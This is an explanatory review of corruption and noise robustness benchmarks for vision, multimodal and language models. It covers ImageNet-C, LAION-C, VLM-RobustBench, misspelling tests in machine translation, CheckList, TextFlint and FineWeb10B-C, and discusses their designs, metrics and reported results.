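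The best attempts to separate the two explanations use drawings rather than corruptions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories. They found that 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy rose with resemblance, from 35% on sketches with no similar image in the web data to as much as 69% on those with a duplicate.

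They then retrained CLIP from scratch without the web images that most closely resembled the test sketches. For each sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected of a network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. Close matches therefore explain about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

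This seems to favour real generalisation, but the deletions left many sketches in the training data. Even if a sketch of a dog was deleted, CLIP could learn from a remaining sketch of a cat how line drawings relate to photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used a stricter test, training CLIP only on natural images, without drawings or other renditions. Across dataset sizes, this model did much worse on renditions than CLIP trained on an equally large ordinary sample. So CLIP can recognise a sketch of an object without having seen a sketch of that same object, but it needs to have seen drawings.

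The matching experiment for corruptions would be to delete all blurred photographs from a web collection, retrain the network and test it on blur, but neither paper did this. In Mintun and colleagues' small experiment with impulse noise, error stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. If that holds at web scale, even a small share of blurred photographs could be enough to keep error on blur low.

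### How LAION-C is built

Li and colleagues instead built LAION-C from six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, each at five levels. As the level rises, each distortion changes as follows.

| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with a patch of another photograph of similar colour | Tiles of 4 pixels | Tiles of 28 pixels |
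| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 regions, shifted by 200% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
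| Luminance Checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid | Brightness changed by 50 | Brightness changed by 150 to 255 |

(The paper calls the Mosaic numbers both tile sizes and the number of tiles per side. Only tile sizes make sense, since more tiles would make the picture clearer.)

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of its categories into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, because people can't reliably choose among 1,000 labels. They kept 273 photographs per class and checked by hand that none contained an object from another class. Applying six distortions at five levels each produces 131,040 test images. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

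The evaluation covered 58 vision models, from older ResNets to large networks trained on web data. The best, a version of EVA, averaged 67.5% accuracy, while a ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, accuracy levelled off among the better models, so that benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them well.

The new benchmark mostly preserves the old ranking, however. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on the full ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, about 83% of model pairs came in the same order on both.

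### Unfamiliar or only difficult

Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on web images. One is the search described above, which easily turned up web images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Another is a difference in features. They ran LAION, ImageNet-C and LAION-C images through a CLIP network and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the collections:

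$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary around those averages. Two collections with the same averages and variation have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This shows that LAION-C is further from typical web images. But the distance compares whole collections, and a network may need only a few similar examples. If one image in 10,000 were a photomosaic, a collection of 400 million would contain 40,000 of them, which would hardly affect its average. Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance avoids this weakness. Some glitched pictures are probably on the web too, since Li and colleagues took inspiration from a public program for making them.

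The remaining evidence is difficulty. Li and colleagues reason that if the same models nearly solve one test and struggle with another, the second is probably less familiar. That is weak evidence alone, because even familiar damage can make a test hard by destroying the information needed to answer. At level 5, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues also chose their distortions partly because models found them challenging, so it is unsurprising that the resulting test is hard. ImageNet-C-bar avoided this problem because Mintun and colleagues matched it to ImageNet-C in difficulty.

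Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment separates the two causes better. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer, already trained on two billion LAION images, on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with LAION-C's distortions applied. The table gives its accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
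| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the distorted images evidently still contain enough information to identify the object, since the network learned to use it. It failed on them earlier because it had not been trained on such distortions. Training helped more with some distortions than others, even when they were about equally hard at first. At the strongest level, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on Vertical Lines, but only from 14.7% to 47.7% on Mosaic. Li and colleagues say that Mosaic and Stickers may be too hard at the highest levels.

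The fine-tuned network may have learned to use traces that no person would notice, such as bits of background between the stickers, but its result still shows that the task can be solved. It also shows that a few hundred thousand images were enough to make these distortions familiar. Anyone who trains on them, deliberately or not, will therefore get a high score that means as little as a high score on ImageNet-C does now. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

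Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, deliberately use difficulty to define "out-of-distribution", but difficulty for people. A person has no list of training images, so they instead measure how far a distortion lowers people's accuracy:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here *l̄*_d and *l̄*_ud are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, both converted to logits, and *s*_ud is the standard deviation on undistorted images. Suppose people average a logit of 3 on undistorted images (about 95% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.5. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 80% then has a score of about −3.2. Unlike ImageNet-C's five levels, this score puts blur, noise and contrast on one scale of severity, but it can't show whether a model's training data included the distortion.

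Xu and colleagues sorted 65 conditions this way and set aside the most severe group, in which people were guessing. Li and colleagues kept such images in LAION-C to leave room for better models, raising each distortion until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer dropped to chance. A LAION-C average depends heavily on how many nearly unrecognizable images it includes, so 67.5% is best used to compare models on the same test.

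### People and recent models

*LAION-C* tested 20 students in a darkened laboratory and excluded the results of one who was too tired. The other 19 each classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 answers. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. This gave them a fairer chance than earlier comparisons, which often showed each image for only a fifth of a second. They also earned a bonus for each block of images in which they beat a set score.

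The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. EVA and EVA-02 are the two best networks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal models (language models that also accept images). Li and colleagues tested 2024 versions of both on a sample of 48,000 images.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
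| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, a large change from 2017 and 2018, when moderate noise put ordinary networks far behind. However, the models' lead comes entirely from the lower three distortions. On the upper three, which scramble the whole picture, the best people average 64.0% and EVA averages 57.7%. The best person also beats every network in the paper's main table on Mosaic.

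The "best person" also differs from one distortion to the next. Each participant worked on only two distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the best of six students is a modest standard for human performance. But using the best score on each distortion raises the human average, and EVA still leads by 12 points.

At least part of the models' success on Stickers may come from a training method that resembles the distortion, even though the distortion can be almost absent from the web. EVA and EVA-02 learned by masked image modelling, in which patches of each training image are hidden and the network predicts what was there. Li and colleagues suggest that this prepares a network for objects that are mostly covered. Their main table supports this for Stickers, where the four networks trained this way score from 34.6% to 53.4% and none of the other 12 classifiers exceeds 24.6%. Two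 of the four had trained on ImageNet's collections without any larger set of web images. On Geometric Shapes, though, the same two score below 12%, worse than a ResNet-50, so hiding patches doesn't prepare a network for every kind of cover.

Even where their accuracy is similar, people and models fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, written κ:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

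Here *p*_o is the share of images that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong, and *p*_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person is right on 60% of images and a model on 70%. They would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of them. If they agree on 68%, κ is (0.68 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.30. A κ of 1 would mean that they make errors on exactly the same images. Li and colleagues report values of 0 to 0.4 in their text and 0.15 to 0.45 in the caption of the matching figure.

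Whether that is low depends on how well people agree with one another. LAION-C can't be used to measure this because it has only one human answer per image. Xu and colleagues used an older set of distorted photographs and found that people's errors agreed more with other people's than with any model's, although the models were also older, such as early versions of CLIP. It is therefore reasonable to think that today's networks reach their scores partly in ways that differ from people's, including by using background details that remain visible when the object is covered. Relying on such details could fail when the object is in a different setting, such as a boat in a car park.

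### What unfamiliar distortions can predict

Li and colleagues had to use unrealistic corruptions, such as 1,200 stickers pasted onto a bird, to find ones that were new to web-trained models. They describe LAION-C as a proxy for unexpected problems, but they did not check whether a model's score predicts how well it handles a real one, such as a new type of sensor fault. That link needs separate evidence, as does the link between ImageNet-C scores and performance on natural shifts.

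ImageNet-C remains useful for a narrower purpose. Someone who runs a traffic camera wants to know whether a model can read a blurred scene, and it makes no difference to them whether the model learned this from blurred web images. A familiar corruption gives a fair estimate of performance on similar damage in use. It just can't show that the model will cope with damage it has never met. (Typing errors, which are common in web text, raise the same difficulty for language models.)

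### Corruption tests of multimodal models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old, and their results on LAION-C are weak evidence about the multimodal models of 2026. Researchers have since tested newer models, mostly ones with open weights, which anyone can download and run. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts ImageNet-C's design into a fixed protocol for questions about images. The broadest of these tests, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), covers 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families under 49 kinds of image change. Of these changes, 42 have three severities and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 conditions. The questions and answer options stay the same in every condition.

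A language model can often guess an answer without looking. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every question with no image and calculated how much of the image's benefit each corruption removes:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}\times100\%$$

On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% with no images. The most damaging corruption lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, about 63% of the 48.2 points that the images added. Image classifiers never needed this correction for accuracy without images, because the image is their only input.

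The correction shows that a multimodal model can look robust because it barely uses the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, images added only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images than with clean ones. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model makes little use of images there, but the improvement is about half a point, and the sampling error alone on 532 questions is about two points.

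On MMBench, noise and JPEG compression usually did much less harm than changes to the geometry of the picture. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and elastic warping. How severe a corruption looked was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. Across the nine models in the main comparison, a strong change in brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1, more than stronger versions of the same blur. Saxena and colleagues suggest that vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, are easily disrupted when the contents of a patch move around, but they did not test this. Noise still harmed some model families, with strong shot noise lowering Gemma's scores by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by about 5.

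Some of the changes may break the rule that a corruption must not alter the correct answer. Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, mirroring it by 6.9 and inverting its colours by 10.1. Mirroring can change the answer to a question about which cup is on the left, and inverting colours can change the answer to a question about the colour of a car. A model that describes the altered image accurately is then marked wrong, so these losses may overstate how brittle the models are. The problem rarely arises with classifiers, because mirroring an animal, for example, doesn't change its species.

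Saxena and colleagues also calculate an mCE, which is 62.9 for Qwen3-VL-30B on MMBench. This can't be compared with ResNeXt-101's 62.2 on ImageNet-C, because they divide by the errors of Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet's, and use different corruptions and a different task.

*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether GPT-5.4, a proprietary model, and 17 open-weight models can identify which distortion an image has and how strong it is. GPT-5.4 got 51.6% of its answers right, and the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9%. Recognizing what a distorted image shows is a different skill, so these scores can't update the older GPT-4o results.

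More direct evidence also shows that people still do better at some tasks. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested people and multimodal models on distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words. People still read them easily, while the models failed systematically. The best networks beat people on LAION-C at sorting objects into 16 classes, but that does not mean they would beat people at reading a damaged sign.

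## Noise tests for text, 2017 to 2021

Language researchers tested their systems on misspelled text before ImageNet-C existed, so they can't have begun by copying it. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017) reported results in April 2017. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) followed in November, eight months before the first version of the ImageNet-C paper. Newer systems have replaced all the ones tested between 2017 and 2021, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the comparisons between kinds of noise are still useful.

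Heigold and colleagues mainly studied morphological tagging, in which a program labels each word with its part of speech and features such as number or tense. They swapped neighbouring letters, replaced letters at random, or scrambled the inner letters of every word. Accuracy on English fell from about 95% to about 80%. Training on the same noise restored it to above 90%, with little loss on clean text. Training on swaps also raised accuracy on scrambled words by about ten points, but slightly lowered it on random replacements. Training on random replacements improved accuracy on both other kinds of noise. Vasiljevic and colleagues had found similarly uneven transfer between types of blur.

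### Misspelled text in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk translated transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They made four kinds of synthetic noise.

| Noise | What the program changes | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two neighbouring letters in each word of four or more letters, never the first or last | nosie |
| Middle scramble | The order of all letters except the first and last | nisoe |
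| Full scramble | The order of all letters | iones |
| Keyboard error | One letter in each word, which becomes a neighbouring key | noide |

Belinkov and Bisk also collected mistakes that people really make, using corrections in Wikipedia's edit histories (French and German) and texts by language learners (German and Czech). They compiled these into a table of words and their recorded misspellings. A program then replaced every word in the talks that had an entry in the table, which changed 40 to 51% of the words in the test texts. They call this natural noise, because people made the errors, although the program determines where the errors appear and how many there are.

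They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives scores for French with charCNN, a network that builds each word's representation from its letters. Each row comes from a separate training run.

| Trained on | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
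| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swaps | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Full scrambling | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Full scrambling, keyboard and natural errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Every kind of noise cut the score of a network trained on clean text by more than half. On natural errors, its score fell from 34.8 to 14.0 for German and from 26.0 to 10.2 for Czech.

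The top row does not rank errors from mild to harmful, because the share of changed words differed between error types. Natural errors affected about 40% of the French words and keyboard errors affected all of them, so a natural error may do as much harm per word as a keyboard error. The keyboard test is also unrealistic, because hardly anyone makes a typing error in every word. In one experiment on German, Belinkov and Bisk varied the share of changed words and reported that even small amounts of noise lowered BLEU substantially.

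Training on one type of noise rarely helped with another. Training on full scrambling helped with swaps, which are a mild case of it, but training on swaps barely helped with full scrambling. None of the synthetic noises helped with natural errors. Geirhos and colleagues found much the same in image networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise and tested on uniform noise.

Training on natural errors worked well when the test also had natural errors, but it lowered the score on clean text by nearly 14 points. The 36.0 is probably inflated, because the training and test errors came from the same table of misspellings, so the network had already seen many of the exact misspellings in the test. Training on three noises at once gave the best average. But the mixture contained the noises in the test, or stronger versions of them, so that average is weak evidence of how well the network would handle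 unfamiliar noise.

Belinkov and Bisk also tried building robustness into the network by representing each word as the average of its letters. The order of the letters doesn't change the average, so scrambling can't affect the translation. This network scored 34.3 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, but that was about eight points below charCNN's score on clean text, and it scored only 4.3 on keyboard errors.

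Correcting the text before translating it had mixed results. Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelled texts through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and then used Google Translate. This raised BLEU from 16.7 to 21.4 for French and from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, still far below the clean scores of 43.3 and 38.7. For Czech it lowered BLEU from 12.3 to 11.2. They suggest that choosing among the many possible Czech word endings would take a much better model of grammar. Hendrycks and Dietterich later tried a noise filter on photographs, and it also did harm overall, though for a different reason.

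Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German human errors to see why synthetic noise had prepared the network so badly for them. About a third were phonetic misspellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". Another third were missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren", and none of the four synthetic noises removes letters.

### Adding missing and extra letters to the training

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues filled this gap. During training, they left 60% of words unchanged and gave each of the others one of four errors: a deleted letter, an inserted letter, a randomly replaced letter or two swapped letters. They drew new errors on every pass through the data. They tested on the same kind of natural errors as Belinkov and Bisk, inserted at three rates and kept out of training. These are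 the BLEU scores for German.

| Words misspelled in the test | Clean training | Training with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest rate, with one misspelling in every two or three words, natural errors lowered the ordinary system's score by 21.7 points, and training on synthetic noise recovered 10.9 of them, or 50%. The recovery was 28% for French and about 20% for Czech. At the lowest rate, with one misspelling in every 30 to 60 words, the training raised the score by 0.2 points for German and 1.2 for French, and lowered it by 0.1 for Czech. Ordinary writing is probably closer to the lowest rate, so most users would have noticed little improvement.

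Deletion was the most useful noise to train on. At the highest rate for German, adding only deletions to the training data raised the score from 12.5 to 17.4, while adding only swaps raised it to 14.0 and adding only random replacements lowered it slightly. Training on all the noises except deletion gave 15.0, less than deletion alone, so the kind of noise evidently mattered more than the amount. This fits the many missing letters in Belinkov and Bisk's sample. Mintun and colleagues later found something similar for images, where having some training edits that resembled the test corruption mattered more than having many edits.

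Karpukhin and colleagues think they succeeded where Belinkov and Bisk had failed because they used deletion and insertion. Their own comparisons support this, but two other differences may also have contributed. They used a transformer, a newer type of network, and left most training words clean, while Belinkov and Bisk had altered nearly every word they could.

### Why the gain disappeared on Reddit posts

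Karpukhin and colleagues then tested their method on MTNT, a set of Reddit posts with human translations, without adding errors to the posts. Training on synthetic noise changed BLEU from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. They concluded that the training made no significant difference, but called the finding preliminary because they had not tried many mixtures of noise.

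The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "natural" means something different in each test. The first test puts real misspellings into carefully transcribed TED talks, so it is a corruption test with unusually realistic corruptions. MTNT is a natural shift, where the writing differs from the training text in many ways at once, including new words and names, terms from other languages, loose grammar and emoticons. Misspellings are not especially common in it, and many of its unusual spellings are deliberate and far from the standard form, such as "catho" for "catholique", which drops five letters. There is no reason to expect a network trained to cope with one stray letter per word to do better on these.

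Image researchers found the same division a year later, when augmentation helped with real blur but did little for photos of French shop fronts. In both fields, training made models more robust to real damage like that used in training, but mostly not to other kinds of differences. The evidence for text is more limited because it comes from one training mixture and one set of posts.

### Tests by capability

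Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treated typing errors as one of many things to check. Their method, CheckList, comes from software engineering, where testers examine a program's behaviour piece by piece without looking at its code. A tester lists the capabilities that a task needs, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events and robustness to typos, and writes up to three types of test for each:

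- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which should not count as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as a typo or a different person's name.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a complaint about an airline should not make its rating more positive.

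Because an invariance test measures perturbation robustness, it needs no labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run it on ordinary tweets to airlines. A model that classified every tweet as negative would pass it but fail the minimum functionality tests. ImageNet-C has no equivalent of the directional test, because its corruptions are not meant to change the correct answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues report a failure rate for each test. In the invariance tests, a model fails only if its answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. If a typo lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.52 to 0.47, the answer changes but the model still passes. The failure rates are therefore somewhat lower than a plain count of changed answers.

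"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" (2020) tested commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers train further for particular tasks. Swapping two neighbouring letters in a tweet caused failures in 3.8% of cases for RoBERTa, 5.2% for BERT, 5.6% for Microsoft's service, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's. In tests of whether the models could identify duplicate questions, the same kind of swap caused failures in 18.2% of cases for BERT and 12.0% for RoBERTa.

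Some kinds of negation were a much worse problem than typos. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three commercial services failed at least 90% of the time and BERT failed 84.8% of the time. Yet BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in a standard set of film reviews. The weakness did not show up there, perhaps because other words in a review often indicate the answer. It would not have shown up in a noise test on the same reviews either.

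CheckList lets each team write its own tests, which can be saved and run on other models. The letter swaps and other changes have no graded strengths. (The paper uses "severity" to mean how serious a tester considers a bug.) This freedom suits someone looking for faults in one product. In a trial with 18 people, those who had the list of capabilities and the tools for writing tests found an average of 6.2 significant bugs in two hours, compared with 2.2 for those without help. But two teams' failure rates are comparable only if they ran the same tests. Later work on prompted language models still draws on the method, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) describes it among the tools available for testing them.

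### Noise across many tasks

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, followed the design of ImageNet-C more closely. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo on five tasks, using seven types of letter changes and seven types of word changes. The letter changes included common typing errors, altered capitals and common misspellings listed on Wikipedia. The word changes included repeating a word, deleting a word and changing a verb's tense. For the three riskiest types of word changes, they checked 200 samples per task by hand.

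As with relative mCE, a smaller drop in Moradi and Samwald's results can make a model look more robust even when it scores no higher on noisy text. One task was to sort questions by the kind of answer they need. With at most one spelling change per question, RoBERTa and ELMo both averaged about 76, but RoBERTa had fallen 17.1 points from 93.1 and ELMo only 8.8 from 84.8. Moradi and Samwald suggest that ELMo benefits from reading words letter by letter, and its smaller drop is consistent with that.

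They graded severity by allowing up to one, two, three or four changes per sample. This scale is easier to interpret than ImageNet-C's five levels, but performance did not fall in proportion to the number of changes. On the same task, BERT lost 15.8 points with one spelling change and 18.3 with up to four. If each further change had reduced the score by the same proportion as the first, four would have lowered it by nearly 50 points. Some questions may have received fewer changes than the maximum. It may also be that only one or two words in a question matter, and that further errors fall on the rest.

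The kind of change mattered more than the number of changes. Common misspellings lowered BERT's score on this task from 90.4 to 58.4, while the other six changes to letters left it between 76 and 79. Common misspellings were also the most damaging change to letters for all four models on all five tasks, possibly because lists of them contain mostly longer words that carry the meaning, while random slips often land on words such as "the". Random typos seem to have been a poor substitute for people's real mistakes, as Belinkov and Bisk had also found.

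The *TextFlint* toolkit (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is much larger in scale. It has 20 general changes, such as keyboard errors and the misreadings produced by scanning software, and 60 designed for particular tasks. Gui, Wang and colleagues applied these to 24 existing datasets and published the 6,903 altered versions, so different laboratories can test models on identical text. Users can also generate their own versions and choose how often changes occur, for example by giving each word a 30% chance of a scanning error, but there is no common severity scale. Models are scored on each task's usual measure before and after the change.

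For one task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news stories, that measure is F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Misspelling the names lowered the average F1 of ten systems from 91.8 to 82.7. Writing out abbreviations in full, such as "University of Science and Technology of China" for "USTC", lowered it more, from 91.1 to 65.1, even though the full form is correct English.

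Some of TextFlint's changes are not corruptions, because they alter the correct answer. In reviews, one of them turns "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" into "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", so a system must now label the opinion of the burgers negative. Average accuracy among ten systems fell from 86.8% to 31.2%. This is a serious failure, and the systems were evidently paying too little attention to which words described the burgers. Corruption tests instead measure sensitivity to changes that leave the correct answer the same, so an average of the two kinds of result would be hard to interpret.

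Gui and colleagues designed many of their changes to the text to expose known weaknesses, and they did not estimate how often users would write such sentences. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that most of the models they tested are "almost unusable in real scenarios".

*NL-Augmenter* (2021) is a collection of text changes contributed by many researchers, along with filters that select particular kinds of examples. It grew out of GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text. It provides tools for building a test, but users choose the items themselves, so a score means little unless they also publish the altered text and the settings.

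Both toolkits offer the same changes for training and for testing. This is convenient for developers who want to repair a weakness, but it removes the separation between training and test changes that ImageNet-C's rules are meant to protect.

### Who borrowed from whom

Like ImageNet-C, the text tests apply automatic changes to existing test items, but citations give little sign that researchers in one field copied the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich list 57 references in the first version of their paper, including studies of noisy speech and damaged photographs but none of noisy text. Karpukhin and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues, and Moradi and Samwald all published after ImageNet-C appeared, and none cites it. They may still have known of it, but they name other influences. Karpukhin and colleagues mention dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.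 Ribeiro and colleagues took their test types from software engineering, and Moradi and Samwald present their work as a complement to CheckList.

Image research did influence the early text studies in another way. Belinkov and Bisk call their misspellings adversarial examples, an idea they trace largely to work on images, but they chose the errors without looking inside the translation systems. This report classes those misspellings as corruptions. Heigold and colleagues cite earlier work in vision and speech recognition that trained on noisy data. Speech recognition is the closest thing to a shared source for the image and text research, since Hendrycks and Dietterich also looked to it for a precedent.

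The designs differ most in what they hold fixed and how they grade the damage.

| Test | What stays fixed | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk | TED talks, human translations, noise rules | Share of words changed, in one experiment | BLEU |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | TED talks, human translations, table of misspellings | Three rates of natural error | BLEU |
| CheckList | Any tests that a team saves and shares | Not graded | Failure rate for each test |
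| Moradi and Samwald | Test sets for five tasks, rules for 14 changes | Up to one, two, three or four changes | Each task's usual score and its drop |
| TextFlint | 6,903 published datasets | Adjustable rate, no common scale | Each task's usual score, before and after |

Unlike mCE, none of these scores adjusts for how hard each kind of noise is. This is partly because ImageNet-C covers one task with one measure of error, while the text tests use BLEU, F1 and failure rates, which have no common unit. A clearer case of borrowing came only in 2026 with FineWeb10B-C, a set of web text with typing errors whose name and five severities follow ImageNet-C's pattern.

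## Rebuilding the image design for text, part by part

ImageNet-C consists of labeled photographs, 15 types of corruption, five severity levels, saved files, and a score that divides each network's errors by AlexNet's. Each part has a counterpart in text, but only the saved files carry over fairly easily.

### FineWeb10B-C as a close copy

FineWeb10B-C, the misspelled web text in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, follows ImageNet-C more closely than any of the text tests from 2017 to 2021.

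| Part | ImageNet-C | FineWeb10B-C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean items | 50,000 validation photographs | Web text kept out of training |
| Corruptions | 15 types in four families | Four types of typing error |
| Severities | Five | Five |
| Saved files | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer | The label of the clean photograph | The next token of the misspelled text |
| Score | Error, divided by AlexNet's | Perplexity |

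Perplexity depends on *p*ᵢ, the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. For a text of *N* tokens, the formula is:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

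The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on web text with either Adam or Muon. Averaged over the four errors and five severities, the 124-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 39.70 with Adam and 37.89 with Muon. For a 354-million-parameter model, the figures were 33.64 and 31.92. The smaller model's scores varied by only about 0.2 across three training runs, so its gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They trained the larger model only once with each optimizer.

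The paper concludes that Muon learns more robust features. However, the smaller model's advantage is almost the same for every type of error, between 4.5% and 4.7%. A model that predicted all text about 5% better, misspelled or not, would produce this pattern, and the table of robustness results has no column for clean text. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced relative mCE to deal with the same ambiguity in images.

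When perplexity is the metric, corruption also changes the correct answer. A blurred beagle is still labeled "beagle", but on FineWeb10B-C the model has to predict the misspellings themselves. No model can foresee that the next word will be "gaot", so perplexity would rise even for one that understood every misspelled word. This may be why extra letters gave the smaller Adam model its highest perplexity (41.05) and missing letters its lowest (37.97). The model has to predict each random extra letter, while a missing letter adds nothing to predict.

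Averaging over severities is also riskier with perplexity than with error rate. Error rate can't exceed 100%, but perplexity has no upper limit, so the strongest severity can dominate the average. If the five levels had perplexities of 25, 28, 33, 42 and 72, the average would be 40, and the last level would account for more than a third of the total.

### How a typing error changes the tokens

An image classifier receives pixel values directly, but most language models receive letters only as parts of tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed list of tokens. One common way to build the list is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair until the list is full. Common words end up as single tokens and rarer ones as several pieces. A misspelled word is usually rare, so one wrong letter can replace a familiar token with two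 or three fragments.

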